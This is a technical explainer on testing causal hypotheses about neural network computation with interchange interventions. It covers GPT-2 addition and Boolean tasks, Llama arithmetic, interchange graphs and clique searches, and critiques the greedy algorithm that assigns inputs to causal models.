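The experiments do not test this model, because each alignment involves only one intermediate variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) make this explicit in their definition of such a test in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Before testing one intermediate variable, they marginalise all the others, removing each one and connecting its causes directly to its effects. Removing $T$ from the model above leaves $P = X + Y$ and $O = P + Z$, which is the XY model. Removing $P$ leaves $T = X + Y + Z$ and $O = T$, which is the trivial model. Both of these models can pass without a test of whether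 the network computes $T$ from $P$.

The accuracies are also averages over inputs, so they don't show how any single input is processed across the layers. The XY model might hold at layer 7 for some inputs, while for others the network computes the total directly from the three separate numbers. The averages would still show XY rising above the other pairs in the middle layers and only the total remaining at the end.

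Testing the link would require intervening on both variables. Suppose DAS has found directions for $P$ at layer 7 and for $T$ at layer 11, and the base and source are again (4,2,8) and (3,9,5).

1. Run the base with $P$ copied from the source. If the XY model holds for this pair, the output is 20.
2. Repeat this, but at layer 11 also reset the directions for $T$ to their values in the ordinary run on the base. If $P$ affects the answer only through $T$, the output goes back to 14. If it stays at 20, $P$ affects the answer by a route that bypasses $T$.
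3. Record the directions for $T$ during the first run and copy them into a run on a third input, such as (1,1,1). If they contain the total that results from the changed $P$, the output is 20 instead of 3.

The second step checks that the change must pass through $T$, and the third checks that $T$ carries the new total. Similar tests could show whether the network computes $X+Y$ at layer 7 from the separate numbers at layer 4.

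### The steps a pretrained Llama model uses

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of one step leading to another. It studies Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model from Meta, without training it further. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues gave the model additions of two numbers from 1 to 100, and questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour time, such as "what month is six months after August?" They then used DAS to look for the starting value, the amount added and the result, searching only at the last token of the prompt.

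The amount added reaches the last token at about layer 15. The MLP in layer 18 then combines it with the starting value. The table gives the best IIA Feucht and colleagues found for the two inputs just before this MLP and for the result just after it.

| Task | Starting value, before | Amount added, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
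| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

On the months task, accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points immediately after the MLP. This drop is much sharper than the change in GPT-2 small, although Feucht and colleagues measured before and after each MLP, while Pîslar and colleagues measured only at the end of each layer.

Plain addition is less clear. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama has already partly merged the two numbers before layer 18. The search may also have been too small. They allowed at most 16 dimensions for numbers with a hundred possible values, and the best results came at 15 and 16, so a larger subspace might have done better.

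The result column has the same limitation as the trivial model. To find the month six months after August, Llama could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. A swap between two questions about months can't show whether the copied directions carry 14 or February, because the output is February either way. An alignment for the answer could therefore pass at a layer where Llama has not yet computed it.

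Feucht and colleagues distinguished between the two possibilities by copying activations between tasks. When they copied activations from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, Llama tended to output 14. These swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting strange errors in which the output was exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Questions with the same answer but different sums also gave different outputs. For example, questions whose answer was March gave 3 or 15. The directions at layer 18 must therefore carry the sum, before Llama converts it to a month.

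Copying activations in the opposite direction showed that later layers use this sum. With activations copied from "6+8=", Llama answered a question about months with "February". Swaps like this worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without a swap. The addition prompt never mentions a month, so Llama must have converted 14 to February after the swap. The evidence is weaker for weekdays, where the predictions work only if Monday counts as 5. Feucht and colleagues inferred that numbering from their own swaps and cannot fully explain it. They also did not study how Llama converts the sum to a month or weekday.

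Llama can also get an early step right and a later one wrong. It often gives the wrong answer to questions like "what month is twenty months after October?" When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions it had gotten wrong into addition prompts, the correct sum appeared 63% of the time, so in those cases the mistake came after the addition.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found similar timing in a related model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, on sums of two three-digit numbers. Probes, small models trained to read a quantity from activations, recovered the sum accurately by about layers 16 to 19. The researchers also applied the network's final output step to its intermediate layers, and the correct answer first became the top choice between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 28. So even in plain addition, the sum becomes readable several layers before the network is ready to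 output it.

The addition in layer 18 can itself be divided into parts. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, whose responses repeat as the sum increases, each with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 2 indicate that the sum is even, and those with period 10 indicate that it ends in 2. Neurons with longer periods help distinguish 22 from 2 or 42. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%.

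The Llama results suggest that the candidate models could be more detailed. A model with one variable for the sum represents it as a single quantity, whereas Llama computes several remainders side by side, and each of these could be a variable with its own alignment. The results don't show which pair a network adds first when there are three numbers, because every Llama task had only two.

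## Testing pairs of inputs and drawing a graph of the successes

At layer 7 of the addition network, every causal model except the trivial one is correct for some pairs of inputs and wrong for others. To find out whether the failures involve particular inputs, an experimenter has to keep the result of each interchange intervention instead of averaging them all. An interchange graph stores these results by making each input a point and linking two points if interchange interventions between them succeed. Pîslar and colleagues call it an evaluation graph, and Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) call it an interchangeability graph in *Bucketing the Good Apples*.

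Each graph is specific to one network, one high-level model and one alignment, so the XY and YZ models have separate graphs of the same 1,000 inputs. Li and colleagues include only inputs that the network answers correctly. A failed swap then counts against the hypothesis, because it can't be an ordinary mistake by the network. The addition network makes no mistakes, so all 1,000 inputs are included.

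### Two rules for drawing a link

Either input in a pair can be the base, so each pair allows two interventions, and their results can differ. Suppose we test the XY model on (4,2,8) and (3,9,7). For the first input, the layer holds $X+Y$ and a separate $Z$. For the second, the network has already computed the total, 19, and stored it outside the directions that the alignment copies. Those directions still hold 12, but the later layers take the answer from the stored total.

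| Base | Source | XY model predicts | Network returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,2,8) | (3,9,7) | 20 | 20 |
| (3,9,7) | (4,2,8) | 13 | 19 |

Pîslar and colleagues weight each link by the share of the two interventions that succeed (0, 0.5 or 1), so this pair gets 0.5. Li and colleagues draw a link only if both interventions succeed, so this pair gets no link.

Their rule also requires interventions to succeed for every intermediate variable. If the high-level model had a second variable $Q = Z$ with its own alignment, a pair would count as a success only if all four interventions succeeded. This doesn't affect the addition models, which have one intermediate variable each.

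Neither rule records which direction failed, since a link of weight 0.5 or a missing link looks the same either way. In the example, the failure occurs when (3,9,7) is the base, which suggests that the XY model misdescribes that input and not the other. An experimenter who wants to know the direction has to keep the separate results as well.

### Calculating accuracy from the graph

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a weighted graph is its average link weight. With $n$ inputs there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so

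$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{2\sum_{i<j} w(i,j)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $w(i,j)$ is the weight for inputs $i$ and $j$, and a missing link counts as zero. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ can each be only 1 or 2, there are eight inputs, 28 pairs and 56 interventions. The table applies the formula to four ways in which the XY model might perform on them. The density is the share of pairs that have a link under the stricter rule.

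| What happens | Sum of weights | IIA | Density | Largest set with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every swap succeeds | 28 | 100% | 100% | 8 |
| Every swap involving (2,2,1) fails, and the rest succeed | 21 | 75% | 75% | 7 |
| Swaps fail only when (2,2,1) is the base | 24.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 7 |
| The copied directions carry $Y+Z$ instead of $X+Y$ | 8 | 29% | 29% | 4 |

Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their method with a graph in which the input (2,2,1) has no links. They take this as a sign that it probably needs a different causal model. An IIA of 75% alone would not have identified that input.

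The density is never higher than the IIA for a model with one intermediate variable, and it can be much lower. If 30% of interventions fail and the two directions of a pair always fail together, 70% of pairs still have a link. If no two failures involve the same pair, only 40% do. Two papers can therefore report quite different numbers for the same experiment if one gives the IIA and the other the density.

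### Sets of inputs with no failures

A clique is a set of points in which every two are linked. If a hypothesis never fails within a set of inputs, both swaps succeed for any two of them, so every two are linked and the set is a clique. Conversely, a swap within a clique can't fail, because it involves only two inputs and those two are linked. Finding the largest set of inputs that a hypothesis covers without exception is therefore the same as finding the largest clique.

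The converse holds only for swaps with a single source. If a high-level model has two intermediate variables, an experimenter can also take the value of each from a different source, so the test involves three inputs. The exhaustive check of the hierarchical equality network included 531,441 such tests. A graph of pairs cannot record these three-input tests, so a clique does not guarantee that they would succeed.

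The size of the largest clique helps interpret an IIA of 70%. If the XY model reaches 70% by holding for 840 of the 1,000 inputs, and every swap involving the other 160 fails, the graph is a clique of 840 points plus 160 points with no links. If the same number of links were placed at random, the largest clique would almost certainly have fewer than 30 points.

A wrong hypothesis can also produce a large clique. If the copied directions carry $Y+Z$, the XY model still gives the right output whenever $X-Z$ is the same in both inputs. The 90 inputs with $X=Z+1$ therefore form a clique, even though the copied directions don't carry $X+Y$ for any of them. A clique's size is evidence for a hypothesis only when compared with the sizes that other explanations would produce.

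### The first studies, in 2020 and 2021

Researchers looked for sets without failures before they described them as cliques. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ by one word. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. Without "not", the second sentence implies the first.

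The suspected algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the changed word became more general or more specific. If the sentences contain "not", the algorithm reverses this relation to get the answer. One test uses the two sentences about plants and flowers as the base and a pair without "not", in which "pugs" becomes "dogs", as the source. Copying the variable from the source into the base changes its value from "more specific" to "more general". The algorithm's answer then switches from "entailment" to "neutral", meaning that the second sentence no longer follows from the first.

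Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places in BERT that might hold this variable and tried some swaps at each. They chose the most promising one, the third-layer vector at the changed word in the second sentence, and tested every pair of examples there in both directions, about 7 million interventions. A greedy search, which builds up a set step by step without trying every combination, found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which no intervention failed.

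The largest set is less than 4% of the dataset. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 members would be below $10^{-8}$. Large sets could also arise if the copied vector had no effect at all, because the algorithm predicts no change when base and source have the same word relation. Each relation accounts for exactly half of MoNLI, so if BERT answered every example correctly, an irrelevant location would give two cliques of 1,339 examples each. Many swaps within each of the four sets did change BERT's answer, which rules out this explanation.

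The set of 98 is also far from a random sample, since it includes only 13 of the 69 more specific words in MoNLI, such as "flowers" for "plants". BERT may therefore follow the algorithm for a family of related words. The search may also have missed larger sets. Geiger and colleagues add that BERT might store the variable in different places for different inputs, which a test at a single location can't detect.

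In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues drew the graph explicitly and searched it for cliques. They used a harder dataset of sentences built from a template, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". To work out whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, one can compare matching phrases and combine the results in a tree. For each intermediate step in the tree, they made a causal model with that step as its only intermediate variable. They tested a version of BERT that answered 88% of test questions correctly and a bidirectional LSTM that answered 46% correctly. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one word at a time in both directions.

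For each causal model and location, they tested all pairs among 1,000 sampled examples that the network had answered correctly, and found the largest clique. They required each clique to have at least one link for which the causal model predicts a changed answer. For almost every step in the tree, the causal model held for a significant number of examples in BERT. The cliques in the LSTM were much smaller, which fits its failure to learn the task.

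The requirement that a clique contain at least one link with a changed answer is weak. It excludes a location with no effect, but the causal model could still predict no change for almost all the pairs in a clique of several hundred inputs. The comparison with the LSTM helps, because the same requirement applied to both networks.

### Relaxing the demand for perfection

Pîslar and colleagues later called the search for perfect sets too rigid, because a single failed intervention disqualifies a set. Geiger is an author of all four papers, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier method.

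A single failure does little harm, since removing one of the two inputs makes the rest a clique again, but scattered failures do much more. Suppose a hypothesis is right about all 1,000 inputs, but small irregularities in the activations break 1% of the links at random. The largest clique would then almost certainly have fewer than 370 members. A researcher who required every pair in a group to pass would conclude that the hypothesis covers about a third of the inputs, although 99% of all pairs pass.

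Large cliques are also hard to find. Looking up every pair in a set quickly shows whether it is a clique, but 1,000 inputs have about $10^{301}$ subsets, too many to check one by one. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, and the running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the number of inputs on the worst graphs. Li and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which can miss the largest clique.

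They also relax the target to a quasi-clique, a set whose density reaches a chosen threshold. They set the threshold at 0.98 in all their experiments, partly to reduce the computation needed for the search and partly to stop a few failures from breaking up a large set. In the example with 1% of links missing, the full set of 1,000 inputs would qualify. Pîslar and colleagues instead set a minimum IIA for each group, with values from 0.8 to 1.

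Both thresholds apply to the average over a set, so they don't guarantee anything about each member. A set of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and a density of 0.98 allows 99 of them to have no link. Those 99 could be all the pairs that include one particular input, so the hypothesis could fail completely for that input and it would still count as part of the group. At a threshold of 0.8, a group of 1,000 could include 105 such inputs. Also requiring each input to have links to most of the group would guard against this.

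### The cost of testing every pair

Each of $n$ inputs can be the base for the $n-1$ other inputs as sources, so a complete graph takes $n(n-1)$ interventions per intermediate variable. The million pairs that Geiger and colleagues counted in 2021 include pairs of an input with itself, which test nothing.

| Inputs | Interventions for one hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 8 | 56 |
| 64 | 4,032 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 |
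| 2,000 | 3,998,000 |

The 64 inputs belong to a second task, in which Pîslar and colleagues had GPT-2 small evaluate short logical expressions. For the addition task, testing the six nontrivial models takes about 6 million interventions at one layer and 72 million across all twelve.

An experimenter can avoid some of this work by recording each input's activations once and reusing them in every swap. For swaps after layer 7, only the last five layers have to run again. Under the stricter linking rule, the experimenter can also skip the second direction if the first has failed, but then can't calculate the IIA. The computing time is manageable for small networks. In the 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues, testing one step of the tree at one layer of BERT took 1.15 hours on average, and the 154 combinations took about 177 hours.

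Most language tasks have far too many possible inputs to graph them all, so researchers have to sample. Li and colleagues drew 512 prompts for one of their tasks and tested all 261,632 interventions between them. On the addition task, a sample of 100 inputs would need 9,900 interventions, about 1% of the full number. A clique of 840 inputs would still be obvious, because about 84 of them would be in the sample. A group of 20 would contribute only two on average, and researchers couldn't tell a link between those two from a chance success.

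Sampling also leaves 900 inputs without a group. Testing each one in both directions against ten members of a group would take another 18,000 interventions, still a small fraction of the number needed to test every pair. Li and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

An experimenter could instead keep all 1,000 inputs and test a random 9,900 of the possible interventions. This would estimate the overall IIA to within about one percentage point and include inputs from every group, however small. But for any particular set of 100 inputs, only about 99 of the 9,900 interventions within it would be tested. That is too few to tell whether the set is a clique, so sampling inputs and testing every pair among them is better for finding groups.

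## Assigning each input to one of several causal models

No causal model except the trivial one fits every input at layer 7 of the addition network. Pîslar and colleagues therefore define a combined model that uses several causal models, each for the inputs it fits best. They also give an algorithm that divides up the inputs.

### Variables that switch off

Take several causal models with the same inputs and output but different intermediate variables, and divide the inputs into groups $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$, one for each model. The combined model has the intermediate variables of all of them. If $V$ is a variable from model $j$, with mechanism $F^j_V$, its mechanism in the combined model is

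$$F^*_V = \begin{cases} F^j_V & \text{if the input is in } \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The null value $\varnothing$ means the variable is switched off for that input. The output mechanism also depends on the group and uses only the variables that are switched on.

Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with the XY, YZ and XYZ models, dividing the inputs by the value of $X$. The combined model adds $X$ and $Y$ first if $X$ is at most 3, adds $Y$ and $Z$ first if $X$ is 4, 5 or 6, and computes the total directly if $X$ is above 6.

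| Input | Group | $P_{XY}$ | $P_{YZ}$ | $P_{XYZ}$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,5,4) | $X \leq 3$ | 7 | ∅ | ∅ | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| (5,2,8) | $3 < X \leq 6$ | ∅ | 10 | ∅ | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| (8,1,6) | $X > 6$ | ∅ | ∅ | 15 | 15 |

They made up this grouping to explain the definition and did not find it in GPT-2 small. Their algorithm's groups are lists of inputs, which need not follow any rule as simple as the size of $X$.

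For swaps within a group, the combined model makes the same predictions as the model assigned to that group. For example, if the base is (2,5,4) and the source is (3,9,7), both in the first group, copying $P_{XY}$ gives 12 + 4 = 16, as in the XY model.

Pîslar and colleagues test a combined model by reusing the alignment already found for each of its parts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trained those alignments on pairs from the whole input space, including inputs that the XY model may not fit. A search restricted to the XY group might find directions that work better for that group, so some failures within a group could come from the alignment rather than the causal model.

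### Strength and faithfulness

Pîslar and colleagues judge a combined model by two numbers. Faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Strength is the share of inputs that belong to a model other than the trivial one:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

In the illustration, $X$ is above 6 for 400 of the 1,000 inputs, so the strength is 60%. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. If every input is assigned to the XY model instead, strength is 100%, but faithfulness is only as high as that model's faithfulness across all inputs.

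Between these extremes, an experimenter can increase strength by accepting more failed swaps. In the earlier example, the XY model holds for 840 inputs and every swap involving the other 160 fails. The table shows how many inputs the experimenter can assign to the XY model before the IIA of its group falls below a chosen minimum.

| Minimum IIA | Inputs in the group | Inputs in the group for which every swap fails |
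|---|---|---|
| 1 | 840 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 861 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 885 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 939 | 99 |

Lowering the minimum from 1 to 0.8 raises the strength from 84% to 94%, but the model gets all the added inputs wrong. In a real network, some of the added inputs might fail only a few swaps, and leaving them out would be too strict. The strength alone doesn't show which kind of input was added.

Strength also does not account for how much of the computation a model specifies. An input assigned to the X model counts as much as one assigned to the XY model, although the X model does not specify which numbers the network adds first. The X model could even reach a strength of 100% at a layer where the network has not yet added any numbers.

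### The greedy algorithm

The algorithm takes an interchange graph for each candidate model and a threshold $\lambda$, the minimum IIA that each group must reach. It tries to assign as few inputs as possible to the trivial model.

1. Start with every input unassigned.
2. For each candidate model, take its graph and keep only the unassigned inputs.
3. Sort these inputs by their number of links, with the best connected first.
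4. Go down the list and add each input to the model's group if the average link weight in the group stays at or above $\lambda$.
5. Compare the groups that the candidates have built, and assign the largest one to its model.
6. Return to step 2 with the remaining inputs. Stop when none are left or no model can take any more.
7. Give whatever remains to the trivial model.

The algorithm is greedy because it always takes the largest group available and never goes back on a choice.

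Pîslar and colleagues give an example with eight inputs (numbered 1 to 8), two models ($i$ and $j$), and a threshold of 0.4. A low threshold suits this small example because both graphs have few links. Eight inputs form 28 pairs, and the links in the graph for model $j$ have a total weight of 8, so the model's IIA over all eight inputs is 8/28, or 29%. This is below the threshold, so the eight inputs cannot all be assigned to model $j$.

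The inputs in this graph, sorted by number of links, are 1, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2, 8, 6. The algorithm assigns inputs 1, 7, 4, 5 and 2 to model $j$. These five inputs form ten pairs with a total weight of 4.5, so the group has an IIA of 0.45. Input 3 comes before input 2 but isn't in the group, so the algorithm must have rejected it and continued down the list.

Inputs 3, 8 and 6 are left for model $i$. Its graph has no links between them, and any group of two or three would have an IIA of zero, so all three go to the trivial model. The combined model covers five of the eight inputs, which gives it a strength of about 62%.

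A group with a single input has no pairs, so the formula for IIA divides zero by zero. If a lone input counted as a perfect group, the algorithm could always assign every input to a nontrivial model. The example leaves three unlinked inputs to the trivial model, so lone inputs evidently don't count as perfect groups.

### Three versions of the same algorithm

The steps above mostly follow the pseudocode. The main text and the worked example differ from it on two points that affect the result.

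| | Main text | Pseudocode | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an input would break the threshold | Stop building the group | Skip it and try the next | Skip it and try the next |
| Which model gets its group first | The one with the largest group | The one with the largest group | The one with the highest IIA over all inputs |

The main text also has the threshold backwards. It says inputs join until the next one would push the IIA above $\lambda$, but it must mean below.

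Stopping at the first failure gives smaller groups. In the example, the group for model $j$ would have ended at input 3, with four members instead of five. The difference could be much larger at a threshold of 1, where a single missing link is enough to reject an input. One early rejection would then exclude hundreds of inputs further down the list.

Which model goes first matters when failures are scattered in one graph and concentrated in another. Suppose model A fails on a random 1% of pairs, while model B fits only 840 inputs, as in the example above. A has the higher IIA (99% against about 70%), so the rule in the worked example starts with A. But at a threshold of 1, A's largest group has fewer than 370 inputs and B's has 840, so the rule in the main text starts with B.

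It is unclear whether a model can take more than one group. The definition of a combined model gives each model one group, and the main text refers to the models that remain after each round. But the pseudocode never removes a model from the candidates after assigning it a group. If a model could take several groups, strength would lose most of its meaning.

To see why, consider again the case where the copied directions carry $Y+Z$, so the XY model passes only on pairs with the same $X-Z$. $X-Z$ has 19 possible values, from −9 to 9, so the graph splits into 19 separate cliques, the largest with 100 inputs. At a threshold of 1, a version that can assign several cliques to the XY model, one per round, would assign it all 1,000 inputs after 19 rounds. The explanation would have perfect faithfulness and full strength, even though the copied directions don't carry $X+Y$ for any input. A version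 that allows only one group per model would stop at 100 inputs, a strength of 10%.

### When the greedy choice is not the best one

Taking the largest group first can use up inputs that other models need. Suppose there are six inputs and three models, the threshold is 1, and each model has links only among the inputs listed here:

| Model | Inputs it fits |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
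| C | 4, 5, 6 |

The algorithm gives model A its four inputs, since that is the largest group. Only inputs 1 and 6 remain, and no model has a link between them, so the algorithm assigns them to the trivial model and the strength is 67%. Giving 1, 2 and 3 to B and 4, 5 and 6 to C would have covered all six inputs. Without A as a candidate, the algorithm would have found this solution, so adding a candidate can make the result worse.

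Sorting by number of links can also miss the largest clique within a single graph. Suppose input 1 has links to 2, 3, 4 and 5, which have no links to one another, while 6, 7 and 8 are all linked to each other and to nothing else. Input 1 has the most links, so the group starts there. At a threshold of 1, inputs 6, 7 and 8 can't join it, and only one of 2, 3, 4 and 5 can. The group ends with two members, and the algorithm misses the clique of three.

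Li and colleagues reduce this risk by building a group from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeping the largest. At each step they add the input that leaves the group with the highest density, regardless of its place in the original order. Starting from input 6, their search would find the clique of three. It could still fail on a larger graph in which the ten best-connected inputs are all outside the best group.

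Any division that meets the threshold is valid, however the algorithm found it. With the same graphs and thresholds, a better search would therefore find a strength at least as high as the greedy algorithm's.

### Results at layer 7 of the addition network

Pîslar and colleagues ran the algorithm on layer 7 of the addition network at thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At the higher thresholds, combining the XY model with either X or Y covered more inputs than any of these models did alone. Combining Z with either YZ or XZ also did better than using any of those models alone. Combining all the candidates worked best overall at thresholds of 0.9 and above. At 0.8, the single models did as well as the combinations.

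A pair of models beating both of its members is less informative than it seems. Under the rule in the main text, the pair starts with the larger of the two groups that the models would have built separately, and can only add to it. The pair therefore never does worse than the better model alone, and does better if the other model fits any two of the leftover inputs. Even if the better model's failures were scattered without a pattern, they would include some linked inputs that the other model fits. The size of the gain matters, compared with the gain from a second model whose failures are unrelated to those of the first. The success of the full combination is slightly more informative, because extra candidates can hurt a greedy search.

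The pairs that helped also give evidence about what layer 7 holds. The X model adds something to the XY model, which it should not do if the network had added $X$ and $Y$ for some inputs and still held all three numbers separately for the rest. The XY model can pass in both situations, but the X model can pass only in the second. One possibility is that for some inputs the network has added $Y$ and $Z$ first, which would leave $X$ separate and make the XY model fail. Alternatively, the XY alignment may not work for all the inputs it should fit, or its failures may be scattered and the X model happens to pass on some of them. Testing the X group with the XY and YZ alignments would help to distinguish these explanations.

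### The Boolean task

Pîslar and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions of the form

$$OP_1\big(OP_2(X)\ B\ OP_3(Y)\big)$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are true or false, $B$ is "and" ($\wedge$) or "or" ($\vee$), and each $OP$ is either "not" ($\neg$) or an operation that changes nothing. Each of the six parts has two possible values, so there are 64 inputs. The network learned to answer all of them correctly.

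The obvious algorithm works from the inside out. It computes $X' = OP_2(X)$ and $Y' = OP_3(Y)$, joins them to get $Q = X'\ B\ Y'$, and applies $OP_1$ to $Q$. The alternative uses De Morgan's laws, which let a "not" outside the brackets move inside if "and" and "or" are swapped. It computes $V = OP_1(X')$, $W = OP_1(Y')$ and a new connective $B' = OP_1(B)$, then joins $V$ and $W$ with $B'$.

For the expression $\neg(\neg X \wedge Y)$ with $X$ and $Y$ both true, the two algorithms go like this:

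| Algorithm | Intermediate values | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $X'$ = false, $Y'$ = true, $Q$ = false | not false = true |
| De Morgan | $V$ = true, $W$ = false, $B'$ = "or" | true or false = true |

As in the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues wrote a separate causal model for each of the six inputs and six intermediate quantities, which makes thirteen models with the trivial one. They used DAS to look for each variable in a 256-dimensional subspace at every layer. They applied the algorithm at layer 10 because the models' IIAs begin to differ there. For example, X has a lower IIA than X′ at that layer.

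The table gives the strength at 100% faithfulness for the combinations whose figures they report, and for the same models on their own.

| Combination | Strength of each model alone | Strength of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| X with X′, or $OP_2$ with X′ | 50% or less | 75% |
| $OP_2$ with V | Below 50% | 88% |

The advantage of combining models disappears at a threshold of 0.8 because each model already covers all 64 inputs on its own.

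As in the BERT study, large groups could also arise if the copied directions had no effect on the answer, because the causal models often predict no change. In "$X'$ and $Y'$", for instance, the value of $X$ makes no difference if $Y'$ is false. $X$ makes no difference for exactly half of the 64 inputs, and the X model never predicts a change when one of them is the base. If the swaps had no effect, those 32 inputs would form a clique, so the X model would cover 50% of inputs at perfect faithfulness. The X′ model could then cover 16 of the other 32, those with the same value of $X'$, bringing the total to 75%.

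These are the same figures that Pîslar and colleagues report for X with X′, so the increase from 50% to 75% does not by itself show that layer 10 holds either quantity. The 88% for $OP_2$ with V is better evidence, because useless swaps could give that combination at most 75%. The result at 0.8 is also better evidence, because the X model must agree with the network on at least 80% of swaps to cover all 64 inputs there, and useless swaps would agree with it on only about 75%. Some of the copied directions therefore affect the answer in the way the models predict.

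The results do not show which of the two algorithms the network uses. If the base and source inputs have the same $OP_1$, copying $V$ and copying $X'$ should lead to the same answer. The $V$ and $X'$ models make different predictions for only a quarter of all pairs, so a group that includes few of those pairs would fit both models about equally well. Testing that quarter separately would be a better way to tell the algorithms apart.

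### Swaps between groups

The threshold applies to each group separately, so a swap counts only if the base and the source belong to the same group. If the groups have sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$ and there are $n$ inputs in total, the share of swaps that the score leaves out is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_g n_g(n_g - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The score leaves out 50% of swaps when there are two groups of 500 inputs, and about 67% when there are three equal groups. In the illustration that divides inputs by the size of $X$, the groups have 300, 300 and 400 members, and the score leaves out 66% of swaps. Another 16% are within the trivial model's group, where success is not evidence about the algorithm. Only the remaining 18% would test the claim that the network adds $X$ and $Y$ first for small values of $X$, and $Y$ and $Z$ first for medium ones.

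The same calculation applies to the Boolean results. X and X′ together cover 48 of the 64 inputs. Neither model can cover more than 32 at perfect faithfulness, so each group has between 16 and 32 members. The perfect score is therefore based on 27% to 31% of all swaps, depending on how the 48 inputs divide. For $OP_2$ with V, which covers 56 inputs, the figure is about 38%.

It is unclear what a combined model predicts for the missing swaps. For example, the base could be (2,5,4), from the group that adds $X$ and $Y$ first, and the source (5,2,8), from the group that adds $Y$ and $Z$ first. In the source, $P_{XY}$ has the null value. Copying it into the base leaves the output mechanism with ∅ + 4, which is undefined. The network has no null values, so the corresponding swap copies real activations and produces an answer, but there is no prediction to compare it with.

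The combined model does predict the result of copying $P_{YZ}$ from this source. The output should stay at 11, because the model ignores $P_{YZ}$ when $X$ is at most 3. If the network returned 2 + 10 = 12 instead, the directions for $Y+Z$ would affect the answer for an input where the combined model doesn't use them. This swap would directly test the claim that different inputs use different variables, which swaps within a group can't do.

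A combined model could easily fail that test, because the alignments for its parts come from separate searches, so the directions for $X+Y$ may overlap with those for $Y+Z$. If they do, copying one set changes part of the other, and the output may change even if the network uses only $X+Y$ for that input. An experimenter could train the alignments together and require the directions to be at right angles, so that changing one variable doesn't change the others.

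Without tests between groups, an input's membership in one group also doesn't show that the other models fail on it. In the example with eight inputs, model $j$ is assigned 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. Inputs 1, 2, 4 and 5 are also the best-connected inputs in the graph for model $i$. They were assigned to model $j$ because its group was chosen first, and model $i$ might have suited them just as well. Claiming that the network processes these inputs by one algorithm and the rest by another would require evidence that the models aren't interchangeable.

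Li and colleagues avoid the problem of null values by testing one hypothesis across all the inputs, so every swap has a predicted output, including swaps between groups. In their experiments, they look for groups with high accuracy within each group and low accuracy between groups. They then use the failures between groups to work out which distinction the hypothesis is missing.

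## Finding where a hypothesis fails and repairing it

Li and colleagues use their method both to find where a hypothesis fails and to repair it. They start with a small logic task, where it is easy to write down the algorithms a network might use, and then apply the method to pretrained language models.

### The four steps

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
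2. Write a hypothesis as a causal model and find an alignment for its intermediate variable, either with distributed alignment search (DAS) or by copying a whole activation vector.
3. Draw the interchange graph and extract quasi-cliques from it.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The researcher then compares the groups, rewrites the hypothesis and returns to step 2. Li and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to decide whether to do step 3. They look for groups when the score is intermediate, because a near-perfect score leaves little to diagnose and one near chance suggests that the alignment is in the wrong place.

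The greedy search grows a group from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps the largest group with a density of at least 0.98. Li and colleagues then remove that group's members from the graph and search again among the rest. After a set number of rounds, the remaining inputs become the last group, whether or not they are well connected to one another.

With this threshold, the first ten members have to form a clique, because ten inputs make 45 pairs and a single missing link would reduce the density to 97.8%. The early choices therefore matter most, since only a larger group can meet the threshold with a link missing.

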